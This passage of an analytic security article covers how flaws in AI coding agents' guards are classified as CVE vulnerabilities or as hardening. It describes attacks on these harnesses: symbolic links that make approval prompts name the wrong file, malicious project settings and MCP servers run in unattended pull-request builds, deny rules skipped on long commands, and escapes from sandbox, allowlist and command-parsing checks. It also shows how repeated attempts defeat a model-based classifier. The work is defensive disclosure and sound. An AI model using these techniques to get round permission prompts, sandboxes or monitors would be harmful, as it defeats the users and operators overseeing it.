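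Microsoft's answer is stronger here than Anthropic's was for TrustFall, because the assistant might still have to ask for approval before acting on the attacker's text. A user who trusts a folder has also accepted some risk from the programs in it. But few people asked whether they trust a project would think they were allowing an assistant to follow instructions in its file names. If the assistant could also access the user's email, the injected text might cause harm that the project's own code could not easily cause.

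### Approval prompts that name the wrong file

Once the user has trusted a folder, prompts for individual actions may be the main remaining guard, and they only help if they describe the action correctly. Adversa published a study of misleading prompts on May 26, 2026, and the security company Wiz published another on July 8. Both studies used symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere. An agent could ask to change what looked like an ordinary project file, and the operating system would follow the link and change a different file.

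Utevsky (2026), in *SymJack*, used this to alter the agent's own settings so that an attacker's code would run at the next start. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reached files outside the project, including the list of keys that can log in to the user's account remotely. Each study covered products from six companies, and the companies disagreed about what the findings meant:

| Company | Adversa's report, May 2026 | Wiz's report, July 2026 |
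|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Out of scope; later version showed the real destination | Outside the threat model |
| Google | Declined as a user attacking themselves | Fixed; still considering a CVE ID |
| Cursor | Declined as a duplicate of an earlier report | Fixed; CVE-2026-50549 |
| OpenAI | Declined because the user approved the command | Not tested |
| xAI | No verdict | Not tested |
| GitHub | No verdict | Not tested |
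| Amazon Web Services | Not tested | Fixed; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Augment | Not tested | Acknowledged; no fix yet |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | Not tested | Acknowledged; no fix yet |

User approval alone does not easily explain why Google reached different verdicts, because the user accepted a prompt about a link in both cases. The target may explain the difference. Adversa's method changed Gemini CLI's settings inside a folder the user had already trusted, while Wiz's escaped the project folder. That distinction would be reasonable if Google treats the folder as the security boundary, although changed settings can still lead to code that reaches the rest of the user's account.

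A more basic problem with OpenAI's argument is that when the user approved the copy command, the prompt gave no sign that the command would overwrite the agent's settings. Claude Code's folder prompt in TrustFall was vague, so a cautious user could at least have investigated further, whereas this prompt gave such a user a specific reason to think the action was harmless.

Only three of the six vendors had released fixes when Wiz published. Wiz emphasizes that most vendors chose to fix the problem, which is true of the four that gave a verdict. The study combines two kinds of flaw. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code prompted the user about the wrong file, whereas Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the disk first and then offered to undo the change. Augment didn't prompt the user at all. When a tool writes before it prompts, the user's later answer can't count as consent, so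 those cases belong with CVE-2025-59536.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the linked file as a configuration file for the user's shell, but the prompt misleadingly described only an edit to a project file. A harness can find the link's real destination with ordinary code, without relying on the model.

Accounts of Anthropic's fix conflict. Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had already led it to add a link warning to the edit prompt in version 2.1.32, on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the affected one. Utevsky, whose method used a shell command instead of the edit tool, saw Claude Code's prompts improve between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129. These accounts may differ because the first warning covered only some of the ways an agent can write a file.

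Utevsky called the result a partial patch because, for some sensitive files outside the project, the warning appeared only in a secondary option that a user could easily miss. In June, Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced that Claude Code, when set to accept edits automatically, now also prompts the user before writing files that can run code.

### What a user has to know before accepting

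The earlier test of an attacker's gain can also account for consent. Let A be the actions the harness permits once the user accepts the prompt, and D the actions a reasonable user would expect from the prompt. The user has agreed only to D, so the harness permits the actions in A \ D without the user's consent.

If code runs before the user answers, the user has agreed to nothing and D is empty. In the studies of symbolic links, D contains a change to one file and A contains a change to another, so the dangerous action is in A \ D. TrustFall is harder because people will disagree about D. Some programmers would expect "execute files here" to include programs the project starts by itself, while others would expect the agent to ask first.

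A prompt can make D realistic without listing every action. The user mainly needs to know whether the project can run code without asking again and whether that code can reach beyond the folder. Claude Code's old dialog covered the first point in one sentence. For an individual edit, the prompt has to show the file that will actually change.

The user also needs to know how long the answer lasts. Gemini CLI asks only once per folder, but a project's settings may change whenever the programmer downloads new work from other contributors, so an earlier approval can cover settings the user has never seen. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a solution for MCP servers. It stores each approval in the user's own configuration, so files in the repository can't be used to grant approval. Each approval includes a fingerprint of the server's definition, and the user is asked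 again if the definition changes.

LangChain's method makes A smaller, which is probably more reliable than making D larger with a longer prompt. Utevsky similarly recommends that Claude Code should not let project files approve their own servers and should require the user's approval for each new server. Organizations can already enforce such a rule through managed settings, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company had rarely seen these settings configured securely.

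Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, although some sessions skip it. Anthropic has also made "auto mode" the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code. In this mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews many of the agent's actions. This interrupts users less, but a supplier can no longer answer a report about one of those actions by saying that the user approved it, and must rely more on the user's original decision to trust the folder.

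### Build runs without a prompt

Software teams often use a server to build and test each proposed change, called a pull request, and some now have a coding agent review the change in the same run. A pull request may come from a stranger and may include new settings for the agent, and nobody is at the server to answer a trust prompt.

Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in this way, skipped the trust dialog and automatically enabled the project's MCP servers. A stranger could therefore run code on the build machine by adding a server to a pull request, if the team's workflow ran Claude Code on it. In a demonstration on Adversa's own repository, the machine sent a planted secret to an address the researchers controlled. On a real build machine, the code could have reached the keys used to publish software. In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could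 Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Polyakov called developers of widely used tools "a realistic prime target", since a compromised build could spread malicious code to everyone who installs the tool.

How much the stranger gains from the agent's behavior depends on the rest of the build. If the machine already runs the contributor's tests with the same secrets, the stranger could steal those secrets without the agent. The stranger gains a lot if the team runs only the agent on unreviewed changes, or gives it keys that the tests don't have.

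Anthropic can reasonably argue that the operator has already decided, because someone on the team chose to run Claude Code without supervision and chose which pull requests would start it and which secrets it would receive. Anthropic's documentation in August 2026 stated that trust verification was disabled in non-interactive runs started with a particular option. A copy of the command reference hosted by Mintlify warns people to use that option only in directories they trust. A well-documented default like this may also go without a CVE ID under rule 4.1.3 if enough people know about it.

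But the operator made those choices before the pull request existed, and agreeing to have an agent review strangers' code does not mean agreeing to start whatever programs the strangers specify. Anthropic's reply to TrustFall depended on the user having accepted the project's configuration, but in a build run nobody has seen or accepted it. If the dialog is the security boundary, nothing in these runs keeps the stranger from the secrets unless the operator adds a separate protection.

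Google treated the equivalent behavior in Gemini CLI as a vulnerability. According to its April 2026 advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI had automatically trusted the folder in unattended runs, so malicious settings in a pull request could lead to code execution. Google gave the advisory the maximum severity score of 10.0, but that score also covers a second flaw that made Gemini CLI ignore an operator's detailed list of permitted commands. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* gives the CVE ID as CVE-2026-12537.

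Since version 0.39.1, an unattended run loads a project folder's settings only if the operator has explicitly trusted the folder. Google made this change knowing it would disrupt some existing builds. The new default is safer because an operator who does nothing no longer trusts strangers' settings by accident, but it still doesn't give anyone a chance to inspect each pull request. For workflows that handle untrusted changes, Google tells operators to follow its hardening guidance and then set the same variable that marks the folder as trusted.

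Utevsky advises running Claude Code unattended only on changes that somebody has already reviewed, and keeping production credentials off any machine that runs it on unreviewed changes. The review then replaces the missing consent prompt, as long as the reviewer reads the settings files as carefully as the code.

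## Command filters, permission rules and sandboxes

An unattended build run has nobody to answer a permission prompt, so the harness has to rely on automatic guards. These guards also matter on a laptop, where programmers see too many prompts to read each one closely. They range from operating-system limits on a running program to a second model that checks whether a command looks safe.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Agent permissions* distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. In Claude Code, a sandbox limits what shell commands can touch, while permission rules allow a tool call, refuse it or require the user's approval. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the harness applies permission rules before a command runs, based on the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limit holds "even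 if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

### How exactly each guard can decide

The guards below run from the most exact to the least:

| Guard | What it examines | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Each attempt by a running program to use a file or the network | The sandbox has a bug, or its limits are too loose |
| Path restriction | The location of a file that the agent wants to use | The harness misjudges the location, or a tool skips the check |
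| Command allowlist | Whether a command is on a list of permitted ones | The harness misreads the command, or a permitted command can do more than expected |
| Command denylist | Whether a command is on a list of forbidden ones | The harness misreads the command, or nobody thought to forbid it |
| Pattern-based detector | Signs that a command is dangerous or disguised | It misses unfamiliar tricks and flags harmless commands |
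| Model-based classifier | Whether another model judges the action safe | It makes some mistakes even when all the software works as designed |

A path restriction can always be decided because a file is either inside a folder or outside it. Commands are harder to restrict because a short one can start a program that does almost anything. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can determine everything a program will do from its text. A command on an allowlist may therefore still be unsafe.

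This order ranks the guards by how exact they are, and a supplier's promises need not follow it. A supplier can make a fairly crude filter a security boundary by promising that no risky command will run without the user's approval, and can offer a strong sandbox as an optional extra.

### What rule 4.1.6 excuses

The CVE Program's rule 4.1.6 covers detection techniques that are imperfect by nature and techniques that make flaws harder to exploit. It recommends that CNAs normally not count a bypass of such a technique as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a fundamentally ineffective technique or a specific flaw in an implementation.

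Antivirus software shows why the rule is useful. Scanners are expected to miss some new viruses, and a catalog that listed each miss as a flaw would need an entry for nearly every virus. But if a damaged file makes a scanner skip the rest of a folder, that is a bug its developers can find and fix.

A classifier resembles the scanner. Suppose it misses a fraction q of harmful actions, and an attacker can make n independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

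1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal and a harness can stop the session after several refusals. A single miss shows only that the classifier is imperfect, which its supplier presumably knew. Retraining may lower the miss rate, but it won't produce a version that a security advisory could list as fixed.

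If a bug made the harness run an action before the classifier had answered, the exception for implementation flaws would apply, because the bug is unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is harder to apply, since the rule doesn't specify how high a miss rate makes a technique ineffective. A CNA could reasonably start from what the supplier claimed the classifier would stop. Some harnesses now let a classifier approve actions that a person would otherwise have reviewed, which makes each miss more serious but doesn't make it a vulnerability.

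Rule 4.1.6 helps a supplier much less with exact rules. A path restriction controls access rather than detecting anything, so a wrong decision is an error. A denylist can fail because it is an imperfect safeguard or because it is implemented incorrectly. If a user forbids one download program and the agent downloads a file with another, the list worked as written but was an imperfect way to prevent downloads. If the agent runs the forbidden program and the harness doesn't detect it, the implementation is at fault.

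### Sandboxes and folder limits

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working folder and need approval for each new network domain. But they can read almost the whole computer, including saved keys. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. As documented, a sandboxed command can read a saved key without violating the default limits, but it does violate them if it writes outside the permitted folders without approval.

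Anthropic has published an advisory for a flaw of that second kind. According to GitLab's copy, mistakes in how Claude Code handled worktrees (extra working copies of a repository) let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder, which could lead to code running outside the macOS sandbox. The victim had to download a malicious repository and run Claude Code on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. Rule 4.1.6 would have been a poor defense, since the operating system can exactly enforce a limit on where a program writes, and the attacker got past that limit through a specific error.

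Anthropic uses the label "Security" less consistently when the harness itself lets a command out of the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, which requires the user's approval according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Changelog* for April 17, 2026 lists a fix for commands that ran outside the sandbox this way without a prompt. The fix appears among ordinary bug fixes, although three other changes in the same release are labeled "Security". An attacker who steered the model could have reached files and networks that the sandbox was meant to block, so the flaw seems at least as serious as the labeled ones. Anthropic also fixed a flaw in the sandbox's network limits without a CVE ID.

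CVE-2025-54794 is the clearest case of a flawed path restriction. Claude Code was supposed to stay within certain folders, but the harness compared only the beginnings of paths, according to the CVE Program's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025). It therefore treated a folder called "project-private" as part of one called "project". If such a folder existed, or an attacker could create one, text that the agent read could lead it to files the restriction should have protected. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw, which the record rates as high severity (7.7 out of 10).

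The comparison method was wrong for every pair of folders with such names, so neither bad luck nor an unusually clever attacker explains the failure. Anthropic's wording also supports the label. In an October 2025 version of *How we approach security*, the company wrote that Claude Code could read files elsewhere but that confining its writing to the project created "a clear security boundary". Having described the restriction that way, Anthropic can hardly call the next failure of the same check a missed opportunity for hardening.

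### Lists of permitted commands

Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but it skips the prompt for commands that Anthropic considers safe. Two flaws from 2025 let other commands run without the user's approval, each in a different way.

CVE-2025-55284 arose because Claude Code's default allowlist was too permissive. The harness could have enforced the list correctly and still exposed a user's file over the network. An attacker who could get text into the model's context could obtain a copy of the user's data but could not change anything. The CVE Program's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) rates the flaw 7.1, also high. Anthropic fixed the flaw by changing the list.

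The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes an error in the harness's command parsing, the step that breaks a command's text into its parts. The error let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt, so someone who could only supply text might gain use of the programmer's account. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), and version 1.0.20 fixed it.

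Neither flaw falls under rule 4.1.6. A developer can check whether each command on a default list is able to send a file to a stranger, and remove any that can. A parsing error likewise has a specific location in the code. Salomon and colleagues describe CVE-2025-55284 as affecting Claude Code's "confirmation boundary" and class it as an ordinary product defect, alongside a flaw in the permission checks of Zed, another coding tool.

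But parsing errors kept appearing. In November 2025, OSV's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (2025) reported an error in how Claude Code interpreted commands for sed, a common text-editing program. The error, which had a severity score of 8.7, let a command that should only have read files write to any file on the machine. In February 2026, OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) reported another way to bypass the write restrictions, also involving sed. Each flaw had its own CVE ID.

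Checking shell commands by their text still stops many dangerous commands, and each known error in the filter had a fix. This record therefore probably doesn't justify calling the method "fundamentally ineffective" or treating the method itself as the vulnerability. But users have good reason to expect more such errors, and a sandbox beneath the filter limits the damage from the next one. The sandbox serves as defense in depth for the filter, even though it restricts commands more precisely than the filter does.

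Allow rules that users write themselves can be too broad in the same way as Anthropic's default list. In August 2026, Anthropic added a warning for rules that have a wildcard, which stands for any text, before the rest of a command. The user may have meant to permit one harmless action, but the wildcard also admits options that can make the permitted program run other programs. When Ishikawa (2026) tested the warning for *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates*, it appeared for a rule of this form but not for the safer form that Anthropic recommends.

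A user's permission rule can do as much harm as CVE-2025-55284, but because the user wrote it, rule 4.1.3.5 on well-documented changes to the defaults would normally keep it from counting as a vulnerability. A warning at startup improves the documentation where it is most useful. The warning is hardening because it leaves the user's permission rule in force.

In April, Anthropic went further and stopped a user's general permission for a file-search program from covering the options that delete files or start other programs. The release notes label this change "Security" but give no CVE ID. Most people who let an agent search for files probably didn't intend to let it delete them, so a CNA could have found an implicit policy against deletion.

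### The deny rules that lapsed on long commands

A deny rule is a user's or employer's instruction that an agent must never take a certain action, such as running a particular program. Adversa's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (April 2026) reported that Claude Code stopped checking these rules once a command had more than a fixed number of parts. Adversa's researchers had forbidden a network tool, and Claude Code refused to run it by itself. When the tool was part of a command that exceeded the limit, Claude Code asked the user whether to proceed and would run the tool if the user agreed.

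According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, Adversa discovered the vulnerability after Claude Code's source code leaked. The code shows that checking every part of a long command had frozen the interface, so the developers limited how many subcommands the harness would check and made it prompt the user above that limit. A comment in the code described this as the safe default: "we can't prove safety, so we prompt". Prompting is sensible when no rule covers a command, but it is weaker than the refusal it replaces when the user has already forbidden the command.

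Adversa's evidence of a broken promise is partly a reply from Claude that the rule applied no matter what other commands accompanied the forbidden one. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic had promised, because a model can be wrong about its own harness. Anthropic's sandbox documentation is better evidence, since it states that explicit deny rules "are always respected", even in the mode where sandboxed commands run without prompts. When Anthropic later let some extensions call tools without a prompt even if the user's own rules required one, it made a similar commitment in the release notes that deny rules and the organization's policy "still apply".

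Under rule 4.1.6, the finding looks like a specific flaw in an implementation. The forbidden program was on the list and in the command, so the harness had an exact answer available and didn't look for it. According to Adversa, a newer parser in the same code did check deny rules first, but Anthropic hadn't enabled it in the public version. Adversa suggested three repairs:

1. Refuse any command that is too long to check.
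2. Add the newer parser's early check to the older one.
3. Compare every part with the deny rules, and apply the limit only to the slower analysis that follows.

The last option would restore the rule and keep most of the speed. It also weakens Adversa's broader claim that agents drop security checks because the checks use up tokens, the units of text that customers pay a model to process. Adversa itself describes comparing a command with a deny rule as text matching that takes little computation.

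The prompt remained, so a user who declined lost nothing. That lowers the severity for somebody who reads prompts carefully, but this prompt didn't mention that a rule forbade part of the command. If an employer had set the rule, the employee may have had no authority to waive it. Adversa adds that an unattended run may approve the prompt automatically, in which case the deny rule would have had no effect. "Critical" seems fair for an unattended run that does this, but exaggerated for a user who reads prompts carefully.

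A similar failure did receive a CVE ID. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code before version 2.1.7 let the agent read a file through a symbolic link even if a rule denied access to that file. The flaw violated a policy that the user had written in the settings, not a supplier default. By the same reasoning, Adversa's finding would be a vulnerability, though probably a less severe one where somebody is present to answer the prompt. Adversa's article gives no CVE ID for it.

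It is also unclear when Anthropic fixed the flaw. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* says version 2.1.90 fixed it. But the release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, mention weakened deny rules only for PowerShell, a different shell from the one in Adversa's report. Anthropic may have fixed both problems at once and described only one. A user who depended on a deny rule would have had trouble telling from those notes whether it worked again. Two weeks later, version 2.1.113 made a separate improvement by having deny rules recognize forbidden commands that another program launches.

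### Detectors that differ

OpenClaw's maintainers would classify these reports in much the same way, although their guard is a detector that warns about commands that look disguised. It checks some routes more strictly than others. OpenClaw's policy on hardening implies that missing a disguise on one route is only a flaw in the detector. The flaw becomes a vulnerability if the missed command also gets past authentication, an approval, an allowlist or the sandbox.

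That approach agrees with rule 4.1.6, and it means the maintainers don't have to hold every detector to the standard of the strictest one. If they did, they would have a reason to put off improving one route until they could improve all of them.

OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, the folder it will run in and its environment settings. If OpenClaw can identify a single local script that the command will run, it also ties the approval to a snapshot of that script. But a script can load other files while it runs, and the maintainers describe the protection of files as "best-effort integrity hardening". They exclude reports that claim only that an approval failed to anticipate everything a program might load.

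OpenClaw would break its promise of an exact match if it ran a different command from the one the operator approved. If the approved script loaded an altered file that OpenClaw had never tried to track, the operator might suffer the same harm, but a report of it would fall under the exclusion. This distinction fairly reflects what the software can check, but it is less helpful to an operator who reads a short script, approves it and assumes the approval covers everything the script will do.

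### Relying on a best effort

Vendors often describe guards as "best effort" even though users treat them as firm. In *Claude Code Permissions*, Freitag shows how to use a deny rule to stop Claude Code from reading a file of secrets, but notes that Anthropic promised in its documentation only "a best-effort attempt" to apply such rules to all the built-in tools that read files. The setting itself doesn't include this caveat, so a user who adds a deny rule for a file and sees the agent refuse to open it will probably conclude that the file is safe.

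The CVE definition covers implicit policies, so the supplier's disclaimer doesn't necessarily rule out a vulnerability. Anthropic accepted that wording can be part of a flaw when it issued the advisory about Claude Code's unclear folder prompt. By the same reasoning, a reassuring label on a setting could reasonably turn permitted behavior into a vulnerability.

If every reassuring word created a security boundary, suppliers would avoid offering partial protections or bury them in warnings, and users would be worse off. But if two words in the documentation could excuse any failure, the supplier would have promised nothing. A workable compromise is to read disclaimers such as "best effort" narrowly. Claude Code's users could infer from that phrase that an unusual tool might overlook a rule about reading files, but not that the harness would stop checking their command rules when a command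 was long.

The supplier can also reduce the gap by having a more exact mechanism enforce a rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's sandbox is on, the harness adds the user's rules for reading and editing files to the sandbox's own limits. The operating system then enforces them on shell commands and every program those commands start. The rule in the user's settings file stays the same, but enforcing it no longer depends on the harness recognizing a file's name in a command.

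An employer can require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it and forbid retrying commands outside it. But any developer can still add commands to the list that runs outside the sandbox, and Anthropic offers no setting to prevent this. The sandbox can therefore firmly restrict a model that an outsider has manipulated, but the employer must still rely on developers not to bypass it.

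## How CVE IDs are assigned, refused and disputed

Suppose a researcher reports that the imaginary agent loads its memory file without checking who wrote it. The supplier replies that a check would only be hardening, overlooking that other users of the machine might write the file. The researcher still wants a CVE ID, and how to get one depends largely on whether the flaw is already public.

### The supplier answers first

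The CVE Program's current rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), version 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. Under rule 4.2.1, the researcher has to give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID. Suppliers know their own code, and a single starting point makes two organizations less likely to give the same flaw different IDs. But the rule also means the company responsible for the product is usually the first to judge whether it has a vulnerability.

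A supplier that accepts the report should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and expects somebody to disclose it publicly. It doesn't have to wait for a fix.

If the supplier refuses or doesn't respond, the decision may pass to a Root or to a CNA of last resort. A Root is an organization that oversees a group of CNAs, and a CNA of last resort assigns IDs when no other CNA has done so.

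| Supplier's response | If the flaw is public | If the flaw is not public |
|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability exists | A Root must decide whether one exists | The researcher must use the dispute process |
| A vulnerability exists, but the supplier won't assign an ID | A Root must decide whether one exists | A requester that is itself a CNA with the right scope may assign the ID, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it |
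| No reply | After 72 hours, a Root must decide | The supplier has to respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed limit |

If the Root finds that a public flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A supplier that doesn't respond can therefore delay the ID by only about six days if the researcher tells the Root promptly and everyone meets the deadlines.

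This gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish, since the 72-hour limits apply only to public flaws. Publishing early could expose users who have no fix, but a supplier that has called a report harmless has little basis for asking the researcher to keep it secret. Anthropic, for example, did not object when OX Security said it would publish its findings about the Model Context Protocol.

Version 4.2.0 also requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing its record. If it doesn't, it effectively gives up its right of first refusal. This matters if a supplier accepts reports only through a bug bounty program whose terms require researchers to keep their findings confidential.

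### When a CNA can't decide

Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and its examples include cloud services and artificial intelligence. The supplier of the imaginary agent therefore can't refuse an ID just because a language model reads the memory file. The supplier can still argue that the flaw gives an attacker nothing new, since that argument would apply equally to ordinary software.

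The rules call for CNAs to use their judgment, especially about implicit policies and insecure default settings. For unusual cases, they recommend consulting other CNAs or people who know the flaw well. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends that it "err on the side of assignment" so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue.

That advice suits many agent flaws, such as one that lets a web page's author leave lasting instructions in the agent's memory file. A CNA might doubt that such a flaw breaks an implicit policy but assign an ID anyway. If people later agree about such cases, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules.

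Assigning IDs this readily creates extra records that someone has to process. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI tools that find flaws. Some participants described tenfold or greater increases in reports, and others said they spent time arguing against incorrect machine-written reports. Rule 4.4.3 doesn't require an ID when a CNA can show that a report is wrong, because the CNA has then reached a clear decision.

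### How disputes work

The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* page, which predates the current rules, acknowledges that "One person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity" and that somebody else may consider the same behavior intended. In such cases, the process was to keep the record, mark it as disputed and explain why. Under the current rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that marks a record as disputed must still explain why. A CNA can also reject a published record, for example after deciding that no vulnerability exists, and must explain that too.

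Under the CVE Program's (2022) dispute policy, people must first take a dispute to the CNA whose scope covers the record, and can then appeal to the Roots above it. Until recently, the only Top-Level Roots at the head of this hierarchy were MITRE (the nonprofit that runs the CVE Program) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency that funds it). Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the third in December 2026. Its duties include coordinating disputes among the CNAs it oversees.

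A supplier's refusal is not necessarily final. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a second CNA, acting on a researcher's behalf, had disputed how a supplier handled a report. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and they initially disagreed about whether the flaw was a vulnerability. The case ended when the CNA that had raised the dispute published a record.

MITRE (2026) says such disputes are common when a supplier uses a "bug bar", assigning IDs only to vulnerabilities above a certain level of risk. MITRE's CNA of last resort can assign an ID after a valid dispute, but it doesn't prioritize the request over others in its queue. A long queue seems hard to reconcile with the 72-hour limit for public flaws. At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA also said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide with incomplete information, because overloaded suppliers struggle to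 confirm findings in time.

### Three disputed records for Claude Code

VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, published three CVE records about Claude Code on April 6, 2026. All three described ways to make the program run an attacker's commands. Anthropic was not yet a CNA.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) shows that VulnCheck rejected its own record on May 29, more than seven weeks after publishing it. To exploit the reported vulnerability, an attacker had to control environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it. VulnCheck explained that someone who can set arbitrary environment variables has access equivalent to running code, which is outside the threat model of command-line tools.

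This is Raymond Chen's airtight hatchway argument, and it seems right for a programmer's laptop. But the word "arbitrary" matters, because an attacker who could set only one variable, perhaps through a badly designed build system, might have no other way to run code. The flaw would then let that attacker do more, but the build system would be the first place to look for a vulnerability.

CVE-2026-35022 was rejected for a different reason. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), the behavior was intended and documented, since Claude Code's built-in help included an explicit warning to use non-interactive mode only in trusted folders. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) shows that the record had been tagged "disputed" on April 13, a week after publication.

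Google made the opposite decision about similar behavior in Gemini CLI's unattended runs, so someone relying on the CVE list could conclude that only Gemini CLI had put build machines at risk.

The remaining record, CVE-2026-35021, concerned how Claude Code opened files in an editor. By late April, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* also showed it as disputed.

### OpenAI's policy and the general rules

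A supplier can publish its bug bar in advance. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA for its own products, did so on November 20, 2025. It generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, including those that users have to act on, but only if they are exploitable and "important security issues". It excludes several kinds of findings:

| OpenAI's exclusion | Related CVE rule | Possible conflict |
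|---|---|---|
| Defense-in-depth fixes | CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not fixes | A change described as hardening might also repair a vulnerability |
| Misconfigurations | CNAs should count insecure default settings | OpenAI might exclude an unsafe default along with users' own mistakes |
| Server-side issues, in general | The type of technology can't be the sole reason for a decision | A flaw in a hosted service can expose customers' data |
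| Issues that aren't "important" | The definition of a vulnerability has no minimum severity | Minor vulnerabilities may not receive IDs |
| Model behavior, such as "jailbreaks" that defeat a model's safety training | The type of technology can't be the sole reason for a decision | A supplier might have promised that its model would resist a particular attack |

The exclusion for defense-in-depth fixes causes little trouble if OpenAI first decides whether an attacker crossed a boundary, but it would cause more if engineers wrote a broad fix and called it hardening without asking what an attacker could have done before the fix.

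The server-side exclusion is the hardest to reconcile with the CVE Program's general rules, which recommend disclosure and an ID for a vulnerability that requires action or risk assessment by anyone other than the supplier. OpenAI could say that customers have nothing to install after it repairs its own servers, and a flaw it has already repaired may require neither. But customers may need to assess the risk if someone could have read their data before the repair. The CVE Program clearly expects some records about hosted services, since it has a special tag for them.

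Most of these rules are recommendations, so OpenAI can depart from them without breaking them. A CNA's disclosure policy must not stop it from following the rules, but OpenAI's policy uses the words "generally not", so OpenAI can make exceptions for server-side flaws. The policy may also help some researchers, because if a supplier has documented in advance that it won't assign an ID to a public flaw, the Root must consider the case without waiting 72 hours for an answer.

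OpenAI's policy covers flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. The general rules apply regardless of who found a flaw, so they would recommend an ID even for one that OpenAI's own engineers found, if users had to act on it. A count of OpenAI's CVE IDs could therefore miss some flaws that the company found and fixed itself.

### How other suppliers assign IDs

Microsoft assigned a CVE ID to the CoSnitch flaw in Copilot after fixing the service, but a similar flaw in ChatGPT would generally not get one under OpenAI's policy. Microsoft also has a bug bar, but it is based on effects on other users and on boundaries, so a serious flaw in a hosted service can meet it.

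Google's practice seems less settled, since it had fixed a misleading approval prompt in its Antigravity coding tool but was still considering whether to assign a CVE ID.

GitHub is a CNA that can assign a CVE ID when a project's maintainers request one. It also hosts advisories with their own identifiers, which begin with GHSA, and maintainers can publish an advisory without a CVE ID. In its public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counted 503 GitHub advisories but only 230 CVE records by November 2, and some findings had both. Someone who searches only for CVE IDs will therefore miss some acknowledged vulnerabilities.

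Anthropic published many of its Claude Code advisories through GitHub. It became a CNA itself on July 28, 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). If a report like the three from VulnCheck arrived today and fell within Anthropic's scope, Anthropic would have the right to answer first.

Having Anthropic as a CNA gives more weight to its view of its own security boundaries. Given its position on the folder trust dialog, it would probably refuse an ID for a server that starts after the user accepts the dialog. A researcher who disagreed could still start a dispute. Anthropic also knows the harness better than an outsider does, so it could identify the affected versions more accurately.

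Anthropic fixed at least one flaw in its own guards without a CVE ID. That flaw was in the sandbox's network limits. Anthropic is now a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so the CNA rules' recommendation to assign an ID to each separate vulnerability applies to it directly.

### AI companies as finders of other people's flaws

AI companies now also find large numbers of flaws in software they didn't write. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026. More than 67,000 CVE records had appeared that year by September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program, Infosecurity Magazine reported in April (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026).

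The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign IDs to the flaws they discover. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and notify suppliers before publishing. Where feasible, they must also propose a fix or another way to reduce the risk, unless the supplier doesn't want suggestions.

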